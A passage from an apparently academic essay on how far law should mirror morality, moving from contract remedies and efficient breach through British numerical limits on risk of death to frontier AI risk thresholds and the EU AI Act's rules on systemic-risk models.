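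The furniture maker also has to limit, or "mitigate", her loss. If she could have bought equally good oak elsewhere for €110 but did nothing, she will recover €10 instead of €20. Shiffrin thinks that, morally, the merchant should normally have to search for a replacement, and she finds it distasteful to give this work to the person he has wronged. She accepts that a buyer should not let easily avoidable losses mount up. But she argues that whether refusing to help is wrong depends on why the seller broke his promise, how much trouble the search would be and how well the two know each other, and that the legal rule leaves out most of these factors. She notes that French law imposes no similar duty.

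Morality also allows the furniture maker to blame the merchant and stop trusting him, and he should feel guilty. The closest legal equivalent is punitive damages, an extra sum that marks conduct as wrong. Courts rarely award them for breach of contract unless the breach is also a tort, such as fraud. In 1984 California's supreme court allowed them against parties who broke a contract and then denied liability without believing their own defence, but in 1995 it confined them to insurance cases. Courts also refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages well above a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the merchant and the furniture maker could not set an enforceable penalty in advance. If by luck the breach costs her nothing, she cannot sue for damages, although Open Casebook's *Remedies* observes that many people would still condemn him.

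The English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) limits damages to losses that the breaching party could have foreseen when the contract was made. Shiffrin argues that if breach is a wrong, it would make more sense to ask what that party could foresee when deciding to commit it. The *Hadley* rule fits the view that a contract sets a price for breaking it.

### Who gains from an efficient breach

Before the merchant delivers the oak, a boat builder offers him €150 for it, its full value to her. The table leaves out his own costs because they are the same whoever gets the oak, and it sets the cost of lawyers and negotiation at zero.

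| What the merchant does | Merchant receives, after any payment to the furniture maker | Furniture maker gains | Value of the oak to its new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers to the furniture maker | €100 | €20 | €120 |
| Sells to the boat builder and pays damages | €130 | €20 | €150 |
| Pays the furniture maker to release him, sharing the extra €30 equally | €115 | €35 | €150 |
| Sells to the boat builder and hands over everything he gained by doing so | €100 | €50 | €150 |

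According to the theory of efficient breach, the law should encourage the merchant to break the contract and pay the €20. The oak then goes to the person who values it most, the furniture maker is no worse off, and the merchant is €30 richer. Damages of €20 also discourage wasteful breaches. If the boat builder offered only €110, the merchant would have €90 left after paying damages, so he would do better to deliver. A punitive award of more than €30 on top of the €20 would make him deliver even when the offer was €150.

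Shiffrin distinguishes two ways of using this theory to justify the law. On the stronger version, people who break contracts "have done nothing wrong if they pay full compensation", as the legal scholar David Slawson writes in a passage she quotes. On the weaker version, breach may be wrong, but contract law exists to make trade efficient and should leave the wrong to people's consciences.

Efficiency may not require a breach at all. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, by the legal scholar Jody Kraus (2007), recounts Alan Schwartz's argument that a right to specific performance would seldom stop goods from reaching the person who values them most. The merchant could buy another load of oak for the furniture maker or, if similar oak were hard to find, pay her to release him. Negotiating a release costs money, but so does proving her loss in court. If Schwartz is right, the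 choice of remedy affects who gets the €30 more than it affects where the oak goes.

Supporters of damages can reply that the furniture maker receives her share in advance, through a lower price. Suppose a better offer arrives for one contract in ten. If the merchant had to share the gain equally, he would give up €15 one time in ten, so he would charge €101.50 to make up for it. On average, the furniture maker would be no better off, and if negotiation cost anything, both would prefer the damages rule.

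Markovits and Schwartz (2012) defend expectation damages and respond to Shiffrin's objection that accepting this remedy does not show that people want the choices it gives the promisor. Her objection is convincing for a customer who signs a standard form without thinking about breach, but less so for two companies that trade every week and have lawyers to write their contracts.

### Contract as promise

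Charles Fried gave a moral account of the same remedy in *Contract as Promise* (1981). On his view, promising is a convention that people use to give each other moral grounds for expecting what was promised. Someone who makes a promise and then breaks it betrays the trust he invited. Fried treats a contractual duty as a special case of the duty to keep promises, so it comes from the promisor's own choice and not from the benefits of trade.

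Fried argues that expectation damages follow from this. The merchant promised the furniture maker a deal that would leave her €20 better off, so if he fails to deliver, he still owes her that €20. Paying only for her wasted preparations would treat him as if he had never promised. Fried also defends mitigation as an altruistic duty that leaves the disappointed party no worse off. In his reply to Shiffrin, *The Convergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), he denies that either rule departs from the morality of promising.

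Fried's argument explains the amount of damages better than it explains why the merchant may pay them instead of delivering. If the oak has burned down with the warehouse, its value in money may be the best the merchant can offer, but while it is still in his yard, the promise seems to require him to deliver it. According to the symposium essay *Holmesian Bad Man Flubs His Entrance*, other liberal theorists of contract argue just as forcefully that the proper response to breach is specific performance.

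### Law that a moral person could accept

Shiffrin thinks contract law should be closer to the morality of promising than it is, but she does not want it to copy morality. She rejects the "reflective" view, which uses the morality of personal relations as a template for law. She also rejects the "separatist" view, on which contract law has its own purposes and individuals must reconcile it with their consciences as best they can. Her own proposal is that law should accommodate moral agents, meaning people who try to act rightly while living under legal rules. She sets three conditions for widespread legal practices, such as contract, that people take part in at the same time as a moral practice:

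1. What the law requires should generally be consistent with a life of at least minimal moral virtue.
2. The law and its rationale should be open to view, and a moral person should be able to accept them without giving up her virtue.
3. The culture that the law encourages should be compatible with good character.

Contract law meets the first condition, because no court prevents the merchant from delivering the oak. It meets the second less easily. If the reason for limiting damages to €20 is to encourage merchants to break their promises whenever they can make €30, someone who thinks such breaches wrong cannot accept that reason. Shiffrin holds that the economic benefits of a wrongful breach cannot count for such a person even as part of the justification.

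Other reasons for the same rule would be acceptable. Suppose a singer breaks a contract to perform at a wedding. A judge might refuse to order her to sing because it is oppressive for the state to force a reluctant person to perform, and because the court could hardly supervise the result. Shiffrin calls these reasons "distinctively legal", and a judge can accept them while believing that the singer should have kept her promise. They apply less well to the merchant, since a court can order him to hand over timber without dominating him.

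Her third condition reflects a worry that lax habits in contracts will spread to promises in general. She has heard people call a tenant a "chump" for feeling bound by her lease when the landlord could easily find someone else. She also describes several couples who had to stop playing Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betrayal, in the 1970s because it was damaging their trust in one another. She does not claim that contract law has had this effect, and says that good evidence would be extremely hard to find. Legal enforcement could also weaken trust, because customers learn little about the merchant's honesty when he delivers if a court would have forced him to.

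Liam Murphy, one of Shiffrin's critics, accepts in *Contract and Promise* (2007) that legal theorists should consider how law affects people's ethical lives, but doubts that a conflict between legal rules and ethical norms threatens moral agency. Another critic, Barbara Fried, suspects in *What's Morality Got To Do With It?* (2007) that little more than "a pun on the word 'promise'" connects commercial contracts with promises between friends. Shiffrin's article contains a partial answer to Fried. Companies make commitments through individuals who ask other individuals to trust them. A sales manager's duty not to lie is no weaker when the person he is dealing with represents a company, and it seems odd that his duty to keep his word should be weaker in that case.

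Shiffrin's accommodation test requires that a moral person could accept a legal norm and the public reasons for it. Unlike the mirroring requirement, it does not require a matching moral norm. A rule that certain contracts must be in writing has no moral counterpart, but it passes because it helps outsiders verify what the parties agreed. A rule that matches morality might still fail, for example if a legislature required sellers to deliver only because this would drive small traders out of business. Shiffrin believes that unacceptable reasons would make even a matching rule suspect, though she does not argue the point at length.

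### Kraus's reply

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract means only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". If the merchant promised to deliver the oak or pay €20, he keeps his promise by paying. Kraus does not think every contract is a promise to deliver or pay, but he argues that critics of damages have ignored what the parties intended. Some parties may agree that the seller is morally free to pay instead of delivering. Others may want him to have a moral duty to deliver but a legal duty only to pay, because they expect this combination to work best for them.

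In *The Correspondence of Contract and Promise*, Kraus (2009) argues from personal sovereignty, the right of individuals to decide how to live. Promising gives people more control over their lives by letting them choose to take on obligations. Legally enforcing every promise would reduce this control, since people sometimes make promises that they don't intend to be enforceable in court. Kraus concludes that most contract remedies, including expectation damages and mitigation, fit the morality of promising once we understand where promissory obligations come from.

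Some philosophers object that even if it would be good for promises to bind us, it doesn't follow that they do. In *Personal Sovereignty and Normative Power Skepticism* (2009), Kraus replies that personal sovereignty is a fundamental value and needs no further justification, just as the claim that reducing suffering is good needs none. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that the value is fundamental. But his point about the parties' intentions can be accepted without that claim, since most people agree that the content of a promise depends on what the parties meant.

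How far the reply removes the divergence depends on the agreement. If the contract gives the merchant a choice between delivering and paying, he does nothing wrong by paying, just as a hotel guest does nothing wrong by cancelling and paying the cancellation fee. Shiffrin objects that a promise to do something unless a better opportunity comes along is not really a promise. Her objection works against a seller who commits himself to nothing, but the hotel guest is committed to paying the fee if she doesn't come.

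If the parties want a moral duty to deliver but only a legal duty to pay damages, the moral and legal duties still differ, and the merchant who sells to the boat builder still breaks his promise. Kraus has shown only that the law may be right to leave the duty to deliver to the merchant's conscience. Shiffrin's moral person could probably accept this reason, because it respects the parties' choice without recommending a breach.

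Kraus's reply is weakest where the parties never thought about remedies or cannot change the rules. Even a promise to deliver or pay full compensation requires more than the law does. If the merchant refuses to pay and the furniture maker spends €8 on a lawyer, an American court will usually leave her with €12, because the loser does not normally have to pay her fees. Kraus defends the rule against punitive damages, which courts would impose regardless of the parties' wishes. It is harder to see how personal sovereignty could justify refusing to enforce a penalty that both parties chose.

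### When the law demands less than morality

The duty to pay damages largely satisfies even the strict version of the mirroring requirement, since a person who breaks a promise without excuse morally owes compensation regardless of the law. Courts do not normally enforce the merchant's moral duty to deliver the oak, which is consistent with the requirement because it allows moral norms that have no matching law.

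The law would be open to objection if it gave the seller a right to break his promise by paying €20 in damages, since he has no such moral right. Some economic accounts describe damages this way, but courts have treated breach as unlawful. In 1938 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Singapore, held that an executor never has a duty to break an enforceable contract, because doing so is unlawful. Jimenez (2022) therefore separates the right from the remedy. The furniture maker has a right to the oak, and there is a reason for the remedy to resemble that right, but other moral considerations also affect what a court should award. Shiffrin finds this kind of reply unpersuasive, because contract law mostly avoids the remedies that would mark breach as a serious wrong.

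The mitigation rule needs more justification than the merchant's freedom from an order to deliver, because mitigation reduces the compensation itself. The furniture maker who could have found oak for €110 loses €10 that she would otherwise have recovered. A duty not to let losses grow needlessly may justify this when she could have found a substitute with one telephone call. When the search is long and tedious, the better argument is that both parties would have agreed to the rule beforehand because it makes their contract more valuable. That argument, like the one for the rule on buyers' deposits, rests on a benefit rather than a prior obligation.

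The same may be true of damages in general. An economist who thought promises had no moral force could still want courts to award the €20, because people trade and invest more when they can rely on one another's commitments. If that argument is enough on its own to justify damages, the duty to pay them has a moral counterpart but does not depend on it, and the grounding version fails for a law that nearly matches morality. The grounding version holds if Fried is right that the duty to keep promises is essential to the justification, even though courts enforce only part of that duty.

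## Numerical limits on the risk of death in nuclear and industrial safety

The duty not to endanger other people is much less definite than a merchant's duty to deliver a promised load of oak, most of which is settled before any court is involved. Almost everyone would agree that a chemical plant may not expose its neighbours to a one in ten chance of death each year, and that a one in a billion chance is acceptable. But people do not seem able to work out by moral reflection alone whether one in 5,000 is too high. Anyone who wants a safety limit that would be justified even if no government had adopted it needs to explain where the number could come from.

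Britain is a useful case because its regulators have published both their limits and their reasons for them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, published limits for nuclear power stations in 1988 and a general version for all industries in 2001. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now inspects nuclear sites, still uses HSE's framework.

### A duty without a number

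The main duty in British safety law sets no numerical limit on risk. Employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about mine safety. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had to take the precaution unless there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

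HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Under the *Edwards* test, a company may have to adopt a precaution that costs more than its benefits are worth, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

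Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death, and a better valve would reduce this to 1 in 100,000. The valve would prevent 0.04 deaths a year on average. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is £40,000 a year. If the valve costs £100,000 a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the *Edwards* test, the plant must still install it unless a cost of two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

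The courts have never set how many times greater than the benefit a precaution's cost must be before a company may refuse it. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report commissioned by the prime minister, describes a working rule in the nuclear industry. The cost must be at least ten times the benefit for the highest risks that regulators normally allow, but need only equal the benefit where the risk is already very low. The chemical plant's risk is near the top of that range, so the same rule would probably require the valve. Fingleton also reports that the case law is inconsistent. Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute.

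The duty itself has a fairly close moral counterpart. Someone who lights a bonfire beside a neighbour's fence ought to move it if that takes only two minutes, whether or not a law requires it. But morality is no more precise than the Act about how much effort a person must make to reduce a risk.

### The limits and where they came from

HSE adds upper and lower limits to this duty. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must normally stop or change. Below the lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors do not usually ask the operator to reduce it further. Between the two, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

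| What the limit applies to | Annual limit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death to a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this level |
| Risk of death to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this level |
| Risk of death to either | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this level |
| Chance that one major industrial site has an accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this level |

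HSE describes these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers.

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) explains the figures. HSE set the limit for workers at about 1 in 1,000 a year because that was the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE then reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year. It observed that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

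For the lower limit, HSE looked for a risk that does not worry people or change how they behave. It chose one in a million, which was about the chance of being electrocuted at home. The 2001 document added that people face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so another one in a million makes very little difference.

HSE based its limit for accidents killing 50 or more people on its earlier, detailed study of Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. After safety improvements there, HSE had put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament had discussed the findings, and ministers had judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

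HSE uses cost-benefit analysis mainly between the limits, to decide which further precautions are worth taking. It had little influence on the upper limits, and consultation had more. HSE wrote the 1988 document because Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE invited comments and published them. Michael Barnes, who led the next inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, then proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it.

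### Whether anyone discovered these numbers

Nothing in this history resembles the discovery of a moral fact. HSE and Barnes studied the same industry and differed by a factor of ten, and neither could have shown the other to be wrong in the way an engineer can show that a bridge will not bear a load. HSE's argument for the public's limit explains why it should be lower than the limit for workers, but not why ten times lower instead of five or twenty.

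The comparison with traffic does not determine the limit either. By 1999, the annual risk of dying in a road accident had fallen to 1 in 16,800, according to HSE's statistics, but HSE left its limit for the public at 1 in 10,000.

Comparing a new risk with risks people already run has a more serious weakness. A miner may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death because the pit is the only employer in the valley, and what he puts up with may be more than anyone should ask of him. The comparison is more persuasive when people know the risk and have real alternatives, as when they choose to travel by car.

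Fingleton treats tolerability as a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, and concludes that the government should make it, not the regulators. He thinks the present targets are too strict. The Office for Nuclear Regulation derives one of them by combining HSE's one-in-a-million level with a model on which the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to radiation dose, by 5 per cent for each sievert:

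> 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

People in Britain receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year on average, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The target for people living near a nuclear site is a quarter of the dose from one flight. Inspectors can use the target only to decide when to stop asking questions, but Fingleton found that companies treat it as an objective and spend heavily to meet it. Passengers choose to fly, whereas neighbours did not choose the reactor, which is a reason to set a lower limit for neighbours but does not determine what that limit should be.

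Governments are reconsidering some of these choices. In March 2026, the British government promised Parliament an independent expert panel on how the nuclear industry interprets HSE's framework. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the panel was due to report by June 2026, and the government also intended to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September. The United States may go further, with a proposal to drop its 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, as described in Brumfiel (2026), *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

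The numerical limits are best understood as specification, since each makes a vague duty precise. No moral norm forbids a risk of 1 in 9,000 but permits 1 in 11,000, so the public's limit of 1 in 10,000 has no exact moral counterpart. But the case for having a limit still depends on the duty not to endanger people, which is enough for the grounding version of the mirroring requirement. Unlike switching from driving on the left to the right, raising the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 would help the company and its customers but expose the neighbours to more risk.

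### Moral theories of imposing risk

Moral theories might narrow the range. HSE distinguishes three "pure" criteria that regulators use, and the first two correspond roughly to rival moral theories. An equity-based criterion starts from everyone's unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A utility-based criterion compares costs and benefits in money. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances. HSE thinks each goes wrong if applied everywhere. The first can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. The second sets no upper bound on risk. The third would require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory. HSE therefore combines them, using equity for the upper limit and utility below it, with technology-based criteria as a supplement throughout.

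A hypothetical power station shows how far the underlying theories differ. It saves each of its million customers £50 a year. Ten people who buy nothing from it live beside it, and each faces the same annual risk of death from it. Only closing the station can reduce this risk. HSE values preventing a death at £1 million, which means that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The example applies the same rate to larger and smaller risks.

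| Annual risk to each neighbour | Maximising expected welfare | Comparing complaints one at a time | Consent of everyone exposed | HSE's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | May run | May not run | May run only if all ten agree | May not run |
| 1 in 15,000 | May run | May not run | May run only if all ten agree | May run |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | May run | May run | May run only if all ten agree | May run |

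On the first theory, the right policy is the one with the highest expected welfare, which is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, each weighted by its probability. Even at 1 in 500, the risk to ten neighbours costs only £20,000 a year on HSE's valuation, against £50 million in savings, so the station may run. It could still run if the risk were much higher. The theory itself sets no limit on the risk, but a welfare maximiser could support a legal limit for practical reasons, for example because companies underestimate their own risks.

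Under the contractualist comparison from the measles example, a policy must be justifiable to each person. At 1 in 500, a neighbour bears a risk worth £2,000 a year to spare each customer a loss of at most £50. Her complaint is much stronger than any one customer's, and having a million customers does not change that. At 1 in 15,000, the risk is worth about £67 to her, which is still more than £50. The two complaints are equal at 1 in 20,000, so contractualism is stricter than HSE in this case. If the station saved each customer £200, the complaints would be equal at 1 in 5,000, and contractualism would be more permissive than HSE.

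Closing a station worth £50 million a year to protect ten people from a 1 in 15,000 risk of death may seem absurd. A contractualist could answer that the station should pay them. Paying each person £70 a year would cost £700 a year in total and more than compensate them for the risk.

This calculation discounts each complaint by the probability of harm. Some contractualists object that if a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, somebody will probably die, and that person's complaint should count as a complaint about death. In that case, almost nothing could outweigh it, and contractualism would forbid ordinary uses of electricity and gas. Discounting avoids this result, but it gives the person who dies no greater claim than the neighbours who survived.

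Requiring consent can be stricter or more lenient than HSE's limit. If all ten neighbours agree to a 1 in 500 risk in return for £3,000 a year each, the risk is acceptable under a theory based on consent, but HSE's limit still applies. If one neighbour refuses, the station cannot run under that theory, even at a risk of 1 in 2,000,000. No industrial society could give every resident such a veto. Consent may help explain why workers have a higher limit than the public, since they chose the job and are paid for it, but this explanation is weaker for workers who had few good alternatives.

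HSE relies on collective decisions in place of individual consent. Its nuclear document says that people can decide whether to take on major risks only through public discussion, representative institutions and the law, and that Parliament and the public must weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its dangers. A vote gives the neighbours a say and a way to remove the people who overruled them, though it does not turn their refusal into agreement.

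None of these theories yields a limit of 1 in 10,000, but they help identify what a limit should depend on, including how much the exposed people gain, whether they receive compensation and whether they had any choice. A single number for every industry ignores most of these factors. Legislatures can accept that loss of accuracy for the same reasons they can accept it when they set a fixed age of consent.

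### A risk to everyone at once

Suppose a legislature applied these limits to a frontier AI system that might kill everyone on Earth. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths each year would be:

> 8,300,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 830,000
>
> 8,300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,300

A risk low enough for British inspectors to leave alone would thus correspond to 8,300 expected deaths a year. No chemical plant is expected to cause that many, because few people live close enough to one to face a risk near the limit. A plant with 500 neighbours, each facing an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, would cause one death every twenty years on average.

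The multiplication also hides the difference between many separate deaths and one catastrophe. If 8.3 billion people each faced a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, about 830,000 would die annually. If each person's risk were the same but came from a single event that would kill everyone, almost every year would pass without a death, but the chance of human extinction within a century would be about 1 per cent.

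HSE's limits for individuals were not meant to cover this difference, so HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. One simple way to extend that limit is to hold constant the number of deaths multiplied by the annual chance of the accident. The limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. For 8.3 billion deaths, the permitted chance would then be about 1 in 830 billion a year, some 83 million times stricter than the individual limit for the public. The size of that gap is a good reason to heed HSE's warning that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium.

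HSE's reasons for its limits also don't apply to the risk of extinction. It defends one in a million as tiny compared with the 1 in 100 background risk of death that each person faces each year. This comparison makes sense for individuals, who will all die of something, but humanity does not face a 1 in 100 chance of extinction every year, so an added one in a million would be a much larger share of its total risk. Regulators can also learn from a local accident, compensate the victims' families and improve other plants, but nobody would be left to do this after an accident that killed everyone.

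The moral theories disagree here too. Suppose the AI system would also prevent 2 per cent of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. It would save 1.2 million lives a year, more than the 830,000 expected deaths from a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. Someone who maximises the welfare of people now alive could therefore accept the risk, but almost certainly not if they also counted the people who would otherwise be born in later centuries.

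Contractualism compares people's complaints one at a time, which leads to a different objection. According to HSE's statistics, a British boy aged 5 to 14 has an annual risk of death of about 1 in 6,900. Reducing this by 2 per cent would lower his risk by about 1 in 345,000, while the AI system would add 1 in 10,000. He would bear a risk about 35 times as large as his benefit that year, mostly for the sake of older and sicker people. But contractualism has trouble explaining why extinction would be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because each person's complaint is the same size either way.

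Political consent is also harder to obtain for AI. A parliament can represent, imperfectly, the people who live near a power station in its own country, but an AI developer could endanger people everywhere, most of whom cannot vote in the country where it is based. HSE faced a smaller version of this problem in 1992, when it noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain. It treated that risk as already existing and accepted, although the British public had no say over the reactors.

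Finally, a limit on the risk from each plant does not limit the total risk. HSE recognised that any reactor in a national programme could cause a major accident, so the risk from the whole programme matters more than the risk from one station. If ten AI developers each stayed just within an annual extinction risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk would be close to 1 in 1,000 a year.

### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

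Frontier AI developers generally do not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Their safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger extra precautions. One threshold might be the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The developer promises to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model if tests suggest that it has reached the threshold.

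Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast frontier AI with industries that have settled methods. In established risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, then analyses the risk, compares the result with that criterion, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. They conclude that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established frameworks and may even undermine them. They add that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it.

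This helps explain why developers prefer capability thresholds. A company can test whether its model gives useful laboratory advice, but it has much less evidence about how many people would misuse the advice and how many of them would succeed.

However, models with the same capability can pose different risks. Suppose two companies have models that are equally able to help build a weapon, so both have crossed the same threshold. Each year, 1,000 people try to use each model for this purpose. The first company's safeguards fail in one attempt in 1,000, and the second's in one attempt in ten. Anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. On average, the first model would lead to one attack every thousand years, and the second to one every ten years.

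Developers can reply that their frameworks also require safeguards suited to the threshold. That answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide whether a failure rate of one in 1,000 is good enough. The decision implies a view about acceptable risk even if nobody writes the number down. A framework that simply requires the best available safeguards would resemble HSE's technology-based criterion and, like it, might still leave an intolerable risk.

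Marginal risk, another substitute, is the amount by which releasing a model would increase danger compared with a chosen baseline. The baseline might be a world in which people have only search engines, or one in which they already have rival companies' models. The idea behind it is sensible, since withholding dangerous advice may protect nobody if the same advice is freely available elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack without AI is 1 in 1,000, and each new model raises the chance by 10 per cent compared with the models already available. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases the annual chance is about 2.6 in 1,000, more than double what it was without AI. Developers would see this increase if they measured against a fixed baseline, but not if they updated the baseline with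 each release.

HSE also compares new risks with existing dangers, such as traffic or electrocution. But it uses these comparisons to choose a limit, which stays in place when another company builds a more dangerous plant. A developer that chooses its own baseline can relax its standard whenever a competitor does, and when a developer writes its own thresholds, no independent institution sets the standard it must meet.

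### Fixing the acceptable failure rate first

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating the value judgement from the test. They point out that no major regulatory framework for AI defines acceptable risk as a number. In their scheme, a public authority first announces the highest acceptable probability of failure (δ) and the range of conditions in which the system must work reliably. Testers then run the system on many samples and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if this bound is no higher than δ.

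Levy and Perl compare δ with the aviation industry's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and with speed limits, which reflect a tacit decision about how many road deaths are tolerable in return for mobility. Engineers cannot derive δ from a system's behaviour, and Levy and Perl do not think developers should choose it. Announcing δ beforehand would also stop a company from looking at its test results and then deciding they are good enough.

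Their worked example is a car's automatic emergency brake, for which they borrow the aviation figure of one in a billion. The authority divides this allowance among causes of failure such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, taking account of how often each occurs. They have not yet used the procedure to certify a real system.

The testing stage would be very demanding at that level. Levy and Perl use a statistical rule called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples a test needs. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a failure rate is at most δ, even if the test finds no failures, the rule requires:

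> n = ln(100) ÷ (2δ²)

If δ is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 billion billion trials. A simpler rule, for independent trials that either succeed or fail, still requires about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Testers might be able to run that many trials with simulated images of pedestrians, but not with attempts to cause a pandemic.

The method is also unsuited to some of the main dangers of frontier AI. It measures ordinary malfunctions within a defined range of inputs and does not cover deliberate attacks or behaviour outside that range. Language models cause difficulties for the method even within that range. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

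The first stage does not depend on these tests. An authority could set an acceptable annual chance of a mass-casualty attack and require developers to use all their evidence to argue that they meet it, much as nuclear operators do for accidents that have never happened. The estimates would be uncertain, and a developer could hide optimistic assumptions in them, but an outside reviewer could challenge those assumptions separately from the limit.

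Levy and Perl say only that the authority must choose δ through a process that is public and defensible to the people affected. The British limits took six years to get from Layfield's recommendation to the revised document of 1992, with a public inquiry and a round of published comments in between. The process continues, and in 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation held an eight-week consultation on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). AI developers release new models every few months, so an authority that wanted comparable public involvement would have to set limits for kinds of harm, such as a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and apply them to each new model.

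## The European Union's rules for AI models with systemic risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets binding safety rules for frontier AI without specifying an acceptable annual chance of catastrophe. It moves in steps from broad values to particular duties. It states its aims, defines a kind of danger called systemic risk, and presumes that models trained with enough computing power pose it. Developers of those models have extra duties, which the European Commission, the Union's executive, can enforce with fines. Only some of these steps have a moral counterpart.

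### From broad aims to systemic risk

Article 1 says that the Act should protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, while improving the single market and supporting innovation. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission likewise promises safety and fundamental rights along with more investment in AI.

The Act's protective aims correspond to a moral claim people had before the Union legislated, the claim not to be killed or persecuted with the help of a machine. Its commercial aims are more like the reasons for the rule on buyers' deposits. One set of rules for 27 countries saves companies money, but requiring a software company to follow 27 different sets would not wrong it. The single market is among the aims partly because the Union passed the Act mainly under its treaty power to harmonise market rules.

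The extra duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, when they pose systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such risks are specific to the most capable of these models and have a significant impact on the Union market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

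The Act's duty is narrower than the moral duty not to endanger others. If a chatbot persuades one man to drink bleach, its developer may have wronged him, but one poisoning is not a systemic risk. The Act also requires developers to deal with systemic risks "at Union level". People on a Pacific island have the same moral claim as people in Lisbon not to die in an engineered epidemic, but an epidemic that never left the island might fall outside the duty. Neither gap violates the mirroring requirement, because in both cases the law only demands less than morality does.

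### Rights protection or administrative order

Many legal scholars describe European technology law as an effort to protect fundamental rights. Anu Bradford made the best-known case for this reading in *Digital Empires* (2023), which contrasts Europe's approach with America's reliance on markets and China's on state control. Mei and Sag (2025) reject this reading in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, arguing that the Union's rights language is "rhetorical cover" for tools that manage risk and keep institutions stable. They trace this preference to Europe's long effort to hold together a politically fragmented continent, and compare European with American law on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They argue that other democracies should not presume Europe's rules are legitimate just because they mention rights, but do not conclude that the American approach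 is better.

Some parts of the Act support one reading more than the other. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools. The rights reading suits the ban on inferring emotions well, because an employee whose employer scanned her face for signs of boredom could object on her own behalf. It suits the rules on systemic risk less well, because they do not entitle any individual to a particular safeguard. Developers answer to the Commission, although members of the public can send it complaints.

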